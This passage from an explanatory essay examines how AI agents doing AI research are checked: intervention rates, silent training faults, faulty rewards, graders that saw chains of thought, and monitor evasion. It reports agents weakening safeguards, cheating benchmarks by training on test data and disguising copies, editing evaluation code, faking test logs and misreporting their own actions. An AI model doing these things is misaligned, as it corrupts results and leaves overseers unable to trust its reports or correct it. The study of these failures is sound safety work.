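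Leaving out uncertain cases can also distort the result. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 had no clear outcome, a company that drops the last 20 reports a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain cases are probably not a random selection. Checking whether a program passed its tests is easy, but whether an analysis drew the right conclusion may be unclear for months. OpenAI's September rates therefore probably describe work with checkable results better than research as a whole.

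Finally, the mix of tasks that researchers give agents keeps changing, which affects the overall success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks, and researchers give them one monitoring task for every four coding tasks. The overall success rate is about 36%. If researchers notice that agents are good at monitoring and start to assign equal numbers of both, the rate rises to 52%, although the agents haven't improved. Infobae reports that OpenAI similarly warned that part of the rise in its own figures may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

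Changes in the workload can also hide some of the agents' improvement. OpenAI found in September that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty. Repeating a fixed set of tasks with each new model would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the workload. But the set would gradually stop resembling what researchers actually do, which is the fault Naam finds with METR's tests.

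### What a falling intervention rate can show

The simplest explanation for people intervening less often is that the agents make fewer mistakes. That probably explains much of the decline at OpenAI, where researchers keep giving agents more work and paying more for it. Fewer interventions also mean fewer interruptions for staff. An agent that runs overnight without intervention saves time even if an engineer spends twenty minutes correcting its work in the morning.

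But people can only correct the mistakes they notice. If agents make a serious mistake in a fraction *e* of tasks, and a person notices and corrects a fraction *d* of those mistakes during the work, the intervention rate is *e* × *d*. The rate of missed mistakes is *e* × (1 − *d*). Here are three invented months:

| | Tasks with a serious mistake | Mistakes noticed | Intervention rate | Missed mistakes |
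|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 40% | 75% | 30% | 10% |
| Later month, better agents | 20% | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| Later month, less attention | 40% | 37.5% | 15% | 25% |

The intervention rate is half its earlier level in both later months. Missed mistakes also halve in the month with better agents, but they rise to two and a half times their earlier level in the month when people pay less attention. A manager who saw only the intervention rate couldn't tell the two months apart.

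Attention per task has probably fallen. Between May and October, the daily work of OpenAI's agents grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher. That is nearly 46 hours of agent activity, so a researcher who did nothing else for eight hours could watch less than a fifth of it as it happened. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Researchers may not need to watch every step, but someone running 16 agents is less likely to interrupt any one of them.

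People can also shift their effort to before the agent starts or after it finishes, when it doesn't count as an intervention. A researcher who has learned what agents get wrong may write a page of instructions instead of one line, and then not need to correct anything. Or she may let the agent finish, throw away half of the result and rewrite it herself. A count of tasks with "one or more" interventions also treats a one-word correction the same as a complete takeover.

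Laboratories could ask engineers to thoroughly check a random sample of the tasks that nobody interrupted. They could also record how often someone has to undo or repair an agent's work in the following weeks. A falling intervention rate would be much better news if the sample contained few errors and later repairs didn't increase. A proper check of a four-hour task might take an engineer an hour or more, but a few hundred checks would give a usable estimate of the error rate.

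Those checks would also need to cover what an agent did along the way. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent can do something like this and still finish its assigned task, and a judge that checks only whether the task succeeded would not mark it down. Similarly, if an agent restarts a training run but leaves behind a small error in the data, the repair counts as a success unless someone notices the error.

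## Training faults that produce no error message

A silent fault is a training error that makes the model worse, or at least different from what its developers wanted, without stopping the run or raising an alarm. A small error that an agent leaves in the training data is one example. The training program can't detect such a fault by itself because it only carries out its code. If the code averages the wrong numbers, the program averages them and moves on to the next step.

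*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault of this kind that affected BLOOM-176B in 2022. This language model has 176 billion weights and took 3.5 months to train on 384 chips. The developers had split most of its layers across several chips but kept an identical copy of a few small layers on each chip. Because of a bug, the program that adjusts the weights capped the size of adjustments for only one of these copies, so the copies slowly diverged. The loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers found the problem after 10 days, while investigating something else, and spent another nine days merging the copies and limiting the damage.

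Faulty arithmetic or data handling, as in BLOOM, is the most obvious source of silent faults. But in reinforcement learning, the code can work as written while the grader rewards something nobody wanted. An evaluation can also be broken and give a damaged model a normal score. These faults need different remedies. A program can often check arithmetic by doing it a second way, but no calculation shows whether a reward matches what people wanted, and a team has little reason to investigate a model whose scores look fine.

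Even a successful repair can introduce a silent fault. Suppose the agent monitoring a run overnight restarts it from a checkpoint, and the program restores the weights but not its position in the data. The model then trains on some of the same text again. It probably predicts that text a little better the second time, so the loss may be slightly lower than before, and the agent reports that the repair worked.

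### A wrong average

Chips often don't have enough memory to process all the text for one weight update at once, so the program processes it in several small batches, adds up the gradients and updates the weights at the end. Engineers call this gradient accumulation, and it should give the same result as processing all the text together.

Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0. The correct loss is the total over all the tokens, divided by the number of tokens:

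(10 × 4.0 + 90 × 2.0) / 100 = 220 / 100 = 2.2

A program that averages the two batch means instead gets (4.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 3.0.

The wrong number matters because training adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. Every token should have a weight of 1/100. The faulty calculation gives each token in the short batch a weight of 1/2 × 1/10, or 1/20, which is five times too much. It gives each token in the long batch a weight of 1/2 × 1/90, or 1/180, which is a little over half of what it should be. So a token in the short batch counts nine times as much as one in the long batch. A chatbot trained with this fault would learn too much from brief replies and too little from long explanations.

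In general, if there are *k* small batches, and batch *i* has *n*ᵢ tokens and a mean loss of *L*ᵢ, the correct loss is Σ*n*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / Σ*n*ᵢ and the faulty one is Σ*L*ᵢ / *k*. The two are equal whenever all the batches have the same number of tokens, so an engineer who tests the code on texts of equal length will see nothing wrong. In instruction tuning, the fault can appear even when the texts are equally long, because the loss often counts only the tokens in the model's replies, which vary in length. During the real run, the loss falls as usual, and nobody knows in advance that it should have been 2.2 at that point.

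Someone who thinks of the right test can easily catch the fault by processing the same 100 tokens once as a single batch and once as two batches. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system at Amazon that does something similar, recalculating the loss at higher precision from the model's raw outputs. An agent could easily write and run such a test.

But the test also needs a statement of what the team intended. A team might want every document to count equally, whatever its length. If each small batch held one document, 3.0 would be correct and 2.2 would be the mistake. The same code produces 3.0 whether or not the team intended it, so an agent that has only the code can't tell whether the result is a fault or a deliberate choice.

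### Rules that a healthy run should obey

Monitoring the loss more closely doesn't work well as an automatic way to find silent faults. *TTrace* (2025) compares a correct run with one that has a silent bug, and the two runs' loss curves stay close together for many steps, as do their gradient curves. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that instead monitors what the training program does at each step.

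Researchers collected 88 silent errors from public bug reports, discussion forums and industry accounts. About a third originated in users' own code and another third in training frameworks, the shared software that runs the training. The rest originated mostly in mathematical routines, hardware and compilers. The collection contains only errors that somebody had noticed and explained, so it may be a poor guide to the faults that are hardest to find.

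TrainCheck looks for broken invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout training. One such rule is that copies of the same layer on different chips should stay identical. Engineers would struggle to write all these rules by hand and keep them up to date, so the tool infers them from programs that people already trust, such as official tutorials:

1. It runs the trusted program on a small scale (at most four chips and 100 steps in the published tests) and records function calls and changes to the model.
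2. It has a few general templates, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this function call always includes that event". It fills them in with what it recorded, which gives a long list of candidate rules.
3. For each candidate, it sorts the recorded cases into those where the rule held and those where it failed.
4. It looks for a condition that separates the two groups, and drops the candidate if it can't find one.

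The last step makes the tool useful for faults like the one in BLOOM. In the trusted program, the rule that weights are equal across chips held in one case for every 38 in which it failed, because most layers are deliberately split across the chips. A method that counted successes would have dropped the rule. TrainCheck found that the rule always held for layers that aren't split, which were the layers that went wrong in BLOOM. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM fault on a small scale, it took effect at the second training step and TrainCheck reported it at the third.

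TrainCheck caught 18 of the 20 real faults it was tested on, each within one step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient caught only two between them, both in models that had stopped learning altogether. TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause in 10 of the 18 cases and came close in the other eight. These results are impressive, although six of the 20 faults came from the collection that had inspired the tool's templates. TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs in popular training software.

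One of the two faults TrainCheck missed also involved gradient accumulation. The program miscalculated the total number of training steps, so training ended too early. Each step was correct, and TrainCheck doesn't track simple numbers such as the step count because doing so would slow training too much. The other fault corrupted the saved copy of the model but didn't affect training, and TrainCheck doesn't examine the temporary values inside the function that saves a checkpoint. An agent that restarted from that checkpoint would start from a damaged model.

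TrainCheck may also infer a rule that permits a mistake if one of the trusted programs it learns from contains that mistake. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem for one type of fault by proving mathematically that a model split across many chips computes the same thing as its original description, but that description could itself be wrong. Neither tool would detect a grader that rewards the wrong behaviour, since a program can follow every rule of correct training and still teach a model something undesirable.

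### An agent with fixed checks at Amazon

Amazon's system, Plumbline, gives more of the search to an AI agent. Engineers use it when training a newly released model on their own data. It compares each part of the training with a reference that doesn't come from the code under test, such as the official model files or an independent recalculation. The agent chooses which checks to run, suggests causes and traces them through the code, but it can't change the rules for passing a check. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records. A person approves the plan, decides on critical changes and confirms every problem.

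In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. At least 16 of the silent ones occurred in runs that passed Plumbline's whole-run check, which tests whether a run follows its recipe and trains stably to the end. In one of those runs, code that loaded the model gpt-oss-20b had swapped the rows and columns of some of its matrices. The matrices were square, so a check of their size found nothing. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, meaning the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in 26 million instead of 23%. The loss then fell and the run passed, but an engineer who knew what loss to expect from a finished model would have been suspicious immediately. The agent found this fault by reading the code, so agents can sometimes notice a mistake before it causes symptoms.

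Other faults were harder to see in the numbers. For the model GLM-5.3-Flash, the training software left out the token that ends a reply, so the model didn't learn when to stop. In another case, the program stored weights with too little precision to register the small adjustments it was making, like adding 0.001 to a number stored to two decimal places. About 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step did not, yet the loss looked normal.

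Five problems occurred when a run resumed from a checkpoint, as in the overnight example, and none produced an error message. In one, the program didn't restore its count of training steps. The resumed run's loss differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7%, whereas two uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. The discrepancy is obvious when there is an uninterrupted run to compare with, but a team that has just recovered from a crash doesn't have one.

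Some of Plumbline's checks have to allow for noise, because rounding makes two correct runs differ slightly. One check fails only if the gradient is off by more than four times the measured noise. On correct runs, Wen and colleagues saw errors of up to 3.44 times the noise, so they couldn't lower the limit much without causing false alarms. A fault that keeps the error below the limit would pass, although it might still matter after 100,000 steps.

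Wen and colleagues report the faults their own system found, so nobody knows how many it missed. They also didn't test the agent separately, for example by hiding known faults in healthy runs and counting how many it found without help. OpenAI's debugging test on 20 past problems doesn't measure how well a model notices faults, because people had already noticed those problems and the model only had to explain them.

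Plumbline also works best when someone else has already built the model correctly. It couldn't fully check DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because there was no independent version to compare it with yet. A laboratory training a new frontier model has the same difficulty with any new part of the design. It can still check whether a checkpoint restores properly or whether the averages are right, but it has no released version to show how the finished model should behave.

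### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a faulty reward. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, but no evaluation score dropped and no training measurement jumped.

People noticed the problem first. After users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI began to look into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. They found that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins 175% more often than before GPT-5.1 came out, and gremlins 52% more often. OpenAI didn't consider this especially alarming, which is understandable, since a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

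A few months later, staff and users noticed an even bigger increase in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Goblins therefore came up nearly 80 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others. Its instructions called for playful language, which explained some of the mentions but not why they had increased from one model to the next.

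The researchers then used Codex to help compare answers from the model's reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward stood out at once. OpenAI had designed it to encourage the Nerdy personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets it scored the answers with creatures higher. Codex probably saved a lot of time, but people had already decided that the creatures were a problem and told it which words to look for.

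The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it, even though only Nerdy answers had earned the reward. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, so a habit in one model's answers can strengthen the same habit in the next. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

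OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause. Employees noticed its frequent mentions of goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. The fault had thus reached a later model that never offered the Nerdy personality. If models produce more of their successors' training data, faults like this will have more chances to pass from one generation to the next.

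Mentions of goblins are harmless and unusually easy to notice. If the reward had instead favoured answers that sounded slightly more confident than the evidence justified, few users would have complained, because a confident answer often seems like a good one. Researchers would also have had no strange word to count.

Automated monitors can find some faulty rewards before release. For an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The monitor detected about 90% of the examples often enough for them to be treated as a severe problem. In one example that it didn't detect reliably, a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader, another model, accepted it. The monitor also had trouble with some examples in which a model did only the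 part of a task that counted towards the score. Both kinds of reward hacking look much like honest work unless somebody checks the answer or knows what else the task required.

### Evaluations and graders that hide the damage

Some of the faults in TrainCheck's test were in evaluations. Many training programs use dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each step to help the model learn more robustly. Dropout should be off during an evaluation, but in some models from a widely used software library it stayed on, so the same model could get a different score each time. Suppose a training fault lowers a model's true score from 70 to 67, but the broken evaluation varies by four points either way. The damaged model might then score 70, and the team would see no reason to look for a fault.

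TrainCheck caught this fault and another that made evaluations misleading when run before any training. In both cases, the software did something a correct program wouldn't. A fault is harder to detect when it changes the model so that an otherwise sound measurement stops working.

Frontier models usually reason in writing before they answer or act, and researchers read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. If a grader can see the chain of thought and gives lower scores when it looks bad, the model may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. Anthropic had a fault that may have had this effect. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) stated that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought.

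The risk report on Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had let the code that calculates rewards see chains of thought. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task), in environments that involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

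Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it's plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model is asked to carry out a hidden task while a monitor watches. Among attempts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview is also more capable in general, so the increase might have nothing to do with the error. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to train a version without the error and compare the two models, which would be very expensive at this scale.

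Anthropic checked its environments before training for opportunities to cheat and for rewards that didn't match the instructions, and found numerous problems. But an environment that exposed the chain of thought to its reward code could pass this check if its instructions were clear and it rewarded good answers. To recognise the fault, someone had to look at the reward code's input and know that it shouldn't include the chain of thought. An agent whose only goal was a working environment would have had no reason to object.

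*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the fault was fairly easy to find. Redwood thinks a person who examined 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have noticed it. It suspects that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure they all hid the chain of thought, but it describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as speculation.

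If 8% of episodes have the fault, a random sample of 100 has about a one in 4,000 chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of missing it. But the person reading them has to know what to look for, and Redwood Research suggests that poor communication about this may have been part of the problem. A sample of 100 is also much less useful for rare faults. If only one episode in 10,000 were affected, the sample would have about a 1% chance of including one.

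Redwood Research also proposes an automatic test in which a program takes a finished episode, changes only the chain of thought, and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader probably has access to text that it shouldn't. Redwood Research estimates that building a fairly reliable process to catch faulty environments before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. An agent could then run the test on every new environment, including those that other agents had built, as long as someone had decided that the chain of thought must not affect the score.

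## When a model checks its own repairs

Agents can test far more of each other's work than people can, so laboratories have good reason to let them check it for faults. How much this helps depends on whether the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks.

Suppose 10% of an agent's fixes are wrong. If a checker misses 10% of wrong fixes, and its errors are independent of the agent's, then 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of all fixes are wrong and get through. If the checker has exactly the same blind spots as the agent, it approves every wrong fix, so the full 10% get through, and people trust them more because they were checked.

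Real checkers fall somewhere in between. Let *s* be the fraction of wrong fixes that fall into blind spots the agent and the checker share, and suppose the checker misses 10% of the rest. The share of all fixes that are wrong and get through is

0.1 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1)

If *s* is 0.3, this comes to 3.7%. Adding another checker with the same blind spots lowers it only to about 3.1%, and no number of such checkers can bring it below 3%. Adding one fully independent check instead would lower it to 0.37%.

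An agent can make the same mistake in its code and its test, as the wrong average described earlier shows. An agent that believes the loss should be the mean of the batch means will write code that returns 3.0 instead of 2.2. If it then writes a test, it will probably check for 3.0 too. A copy of the same model with the same instructions may well approve both the code and the test.

An independent check also becomes weaker when an agent can keep submitting fixes until one passes, even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat. If each wrong fix has a 10% chance of passing and the agent submits 20 different ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

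### Better scores without better work

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write faster kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which sometimes let it avoid the check for correct results. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana admitted the problem after outside analysis failed to confirm the speed-ups, and then strengthened the evaluation. Although the evaluation code was a separate program that didn't share the language models' blind spots, the system was likely to find any weakness in the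 scoring because it generated many candidates and kept the ones that scored well.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps versions that do well on coding tests. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, found that it sometimes produced fake logs of tests it had never run. They then scored new versions on avoiding such fakes, and at least one version got a high score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect them. The developers discovered this by looking through the saved record of the system's changes to itself.

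Agents that train other models have cheated in similar ways. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a small model that had only been pre-trained, and ten hours on one chip to improve the model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model. Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% before this training and 51.1% for the developers' own finished versions.

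Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the code and data from each run. It flagged 23 violations by five of the agents added in a later round of tests, including 12 by Opus 4.6 in 84 runs. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times so its model would memorise them. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and once added a suffix to the function names, which made the copies harder to recognise. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model. In an earlier version of the experiment, OpenAI's Codex edited the evaluation software to raise its score.

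Some of the violations may have been honest mistakes. One benchmark stored its test questions under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used them for training. In another run, the same agent acknowledged after two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API, but it generated some anyway at about hour seven. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could see. An accidental violation inflates the score just as much as a deliberate one, so a team that relies on the score needs to catch both.

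The audit worked because it examined how agents had produced their scores. Frank comments in the code also helped, such as a note by MiniMax M2.5 that it was repeating the data to overfit to the benchmark. An agent that left fewer such comments would be harder to catch. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their AI judge can miss violations or flag runs that have none. They also suggest that more capable agents break the rules more, but their results offer only weak support for this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no violations.

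Explicit rules seem to prevent some cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes a version of the same experiment that omitted the four rules against specific cheats, and agents trained on the test set in several runs. However, the number of runs was small, and similar experiments with pre-training produced no clear cheating. Even if rules help, a list of forbidden methods will always leave some out.

Agents often write down what they are doing, so a monitor can look for signs of cheating in what they write. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with opportunities to take shortcuts, and they exploited these in 0% to 13.9% of attempts, depending on the model. In 72% of reward hacking cases, the chain of thought included an explicit justification. A monitor that relied on such statements would miss the other 28%. Some models that almost never cheated on the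 standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a clean record on easy repairs may not carry over to difficult ones. MIRI, an AI safety organisation, reports in its overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that exploits are also starting to involve more steps, which will probably make them harder to trace.

### A model that edits its own weights

The agents in the experiments above changed code or trained other models. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let the open model Qwen3.5 27B write code to read and change its own weights. The model could also run itself up to 20 times to answer practice problems or examine its internal activity. The software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out every change by reasoning.

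In one session, about 80% of the model's practice answers ran out of space before they were finished, but 96% of the finished answers were correct. The model looked for a pattern in its internal activity that separated finished from unfinished answers, and slightly weakened this pattern in one early layer. On 39 practice problems, the model measured a rise in accuracy from 22.4% to 29.6%, a gain of about 7 points. When Fan and colleagues tested the edit on 490 new mathematics problems, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose 1.1 points, from 57.2% to 58.3%. The longer answers that the researchers allowed may explain part of the difference, but the model had also used the practice problems to find the edit, so they were a poor test of it.

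The model found a similar problem in an earlier session. An edit helped on ten problems that the model had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty, so the model tried to withdraw it. Its final message contained the code to do this, but the researchers' software didn't run it, so the edit stayed in place. Anyone who relied on that message would have thought the edit was gone.

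Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. The one with 4 billion added random noise to its weights, continued after its tests showed it could no longer solve anything, and withdrew its edits only at the end. The one with 9 billion tested its edit only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not reveal a loss of accuracy. It submitted the edit, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero. A person who looked at the choice of test problems could have spotted the mistake without understanding the edit.

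The 27B model also tried to repair a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues had filled eight rows of one of the copy's matrices with large random numbers, leaving it unable to solve anything. The model traced the damage to the right matrix and limited the extreme values there, but it also changed 19 other matrices. The copy's accuracy rose to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55%, so the unnecessary changes had undone much of the repair. The model had tested the repaired copy against the damaged one, so even a flawed repair looked like a clear success.

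In all of these sessions, the model alone decided whether to submit its edit. Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an outside check. They reserved some practice problems that the model couldn't see, tested its chosen edit on 256 of them, and let the model submit or withdraw the edit after seeing the result. In three sessions, the model had already rejected all its edits before this check. The other five went as follows, with changes in percentage points:

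| Session | Outside check | Model's decision | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | Submit | +0.5 |
| 2 | +6.6 | Submit | +4.0 |
| 5 | +0.2 | Withdraw | Not tested |
| 6 | +0.2 | Withdraw | Not tested |
| 8 | +2.5 | Submit | +6.6 |

The best gain rose from 1.1 points without an outside check to 6.6 points with one, but the check probably doesn't explain the improvement. It ran only after the model had settled on an edit, so it could stop a bad edit but not improve a good one. It also gave the same result for the edits in sessions 1 and 8, which performed very differently on new problems. Fan and colleagues had made other changes that could have helped the model find better edits. They let it test up to four edits side by side, instructed it to test the parts of an edit separately, and gave it an extra half hour. To isolate the effect of the check, they would have to run the new sessions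 both with and without it.

The 6.6 points are also the best result of eight attempts. If sessions without a submitted edit count as zero, the average gain is (0.5 + 4.0 + 6.6) / 8, or about 1.4 points. Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights, so the model was not building on its earlier improvements, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The sessions differed only in their random seeds, so the three gains were equally likely to come in any of six orders, only one of which gives a steady rise.

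The best edit mostly seems to have helped the model finish its answers. The share that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, about as much as accuracy rose. This is useful, but it doesn't suggest that the model became much better at mathematics.

Fan and colleagues want each new version that a model makes of itself to be evaluated for safety as well as task performance, and confirmed by a person before anyone uses it. Their own figures show why accuracy alone isn't enough, since a mathematics test doesn't measure whether an edit also changed how the model responds to dangerous requests. Other researchers are already trying the same approach without human intervention. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edited its own weights between tasks, kept one edit and rejected the rest.

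### How a fault reaches the next model

A faulty repair can affect models trained long after the one that made it. If an agent leaves a wrong average in the shared training code, every model the company trains with that code will have the same problem, however different the models are. A fault can also spread through a grader. Suppose a model that grades answers accepts confident wrong ones. Its successor learns to produce such answers and may also learn to rate them highly. If the successor then becomes the grader, it may repeat the mistake, and an engineer who compares the two models' grades will find that they agree.

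Generated training data is another route. OpenAI's goblins spread partly in this way, but researchers could at least search the data for the word. In subliminal learning, a model passes on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

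1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation that depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. Training the student to produce similar numbers moves its weights in a direction that also makes other parts of its behaviour more like the teacher's. The same change in weights would have a different effect on a model that started from different weights.

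Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that identical starting weights help a lot but aren't necessary for subliminal learning. They used small models with about 160 million weights and counted the runs in which a student named the animal with a higher probability than any of the control students. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points in those runs. When they had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.

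Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments with larger models, it appeared when they trained a small add-on to the weights (a common method called LoRA) but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that came before the question. One student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none. The original model mentioned them in 9%. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the weights of one of their small models, so LoRA is not always necessary. Neither result is strong evidence about frontier models, which are far larger.

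The effect would matter most when companies train a model on the output of a closely related model, such as an earlier version with the same starting weights. Researchers can't rely on reading the data to prevent it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model that preferred a particular animal paraphrased ordinary text, and training on the paraphrases raised the student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Testing the student for the teacher's trait can also miss the effect, because a preference for one colour can turn up in the student as a preference for another (*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, 2026).

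Examining the student's weights may work better. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) developed a method that identified the inherited trait from the weights of nearly every student they tested. But the traits were simple, deliberately planted preferences, and a tendency to approve weak evidence might be much harder to recognise.

### Can checks be independent without a person?

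People often reply that an independent check doesn't require a human. A laboratory could use a different model as the checker, test on problems the agent has never seen, or demand a mathematical proof. Each can remove some of the errors that the agent and its checker share.

A different model is most useful for catching faults specific to one model or its close relatives, including traits that spread through subliminal learning. It also works well when the fault is clear once somebody looks for it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor and Lynch, 2025) compared ways of detecting reward hacking in coding tasks against human review, and found an AI judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. But different companies train their models on much of the same public text, so their models may share misconceptions. If the instructions are vague, two models may also make the same wrong guess about what the team wanted.

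A laboratory could plant known faults to measure how often two models miss the same ones. If each model misses 10% of the faults and their errors are independent, about 1% should get past both. If 6% get past both, the second model adds much less protection than its own error rate suggests.

Held-out tests, which use problems the agent never sees, work when those problems closely resemble the model's eventual use. They are good at exposing memorised answers but less useful when an agent knows how the scoring works. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that such an agent can shape its solution to the metric even if the test data are in a separate environment. Gabor and Lynch found that held-out tests improved detection only minimally in their coding tasks. A good result may also fail to carry over to larger models. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on whether a weak model can supervise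 a stronger one, agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23%. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases.

Chance can also make a useless edit look like an improvement. If an edit does nothing, the edited model will still score higher than the original on a held-out test nearly half the time, so a system that accepts any higher score will soon accept a useless edit. The check by Fan and colleagues had a standard error of 1.2 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a gain of half a point from one of three. Halving that error would take about four times as many problems. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes another system for editing weights, which uses separate sets of problems to screen edits, decide whether to keep them, and measure the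 final result. The last set can show whether an edit was kept because of a lucky score, as long as nobody then uses that set to choose edits.

Proofs can provide the most independent checks. A small, well-tested program can verify every step of a proof, so it doesn't matter whether the agent that wrote it was careless or dishonest. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was useful. Proofs are practical for narrow claims, such as the one that TrainVerify proves about models split across many chips. Nobody has defined good reasoning or honest behaviour precisely enough to prove that a whole model has them, which is why Fan and colleagues tested their edits instead.

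A human reviewer isn't automatically independent either. An engineer who reads only an agent's summary of its repair will probably miss whatever the agent missed. The Twitter user who exposed the faulty kernels examined the code itself and so learned more than Sakana's scores could show.

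## Choosing what to try and deciding what to believe

An engineer who checks a repair usually knows what it should do, but researchers often start without knowing what the right result is. They decide which of many possible experiments to run on the available chips, and when an experiment disappoints, they decide whether the idea or the experiment was bad. AI agents have become very good at raising a score they are given, but they do much worse when nobody has turned the question into a score.

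### Work with a fixed score

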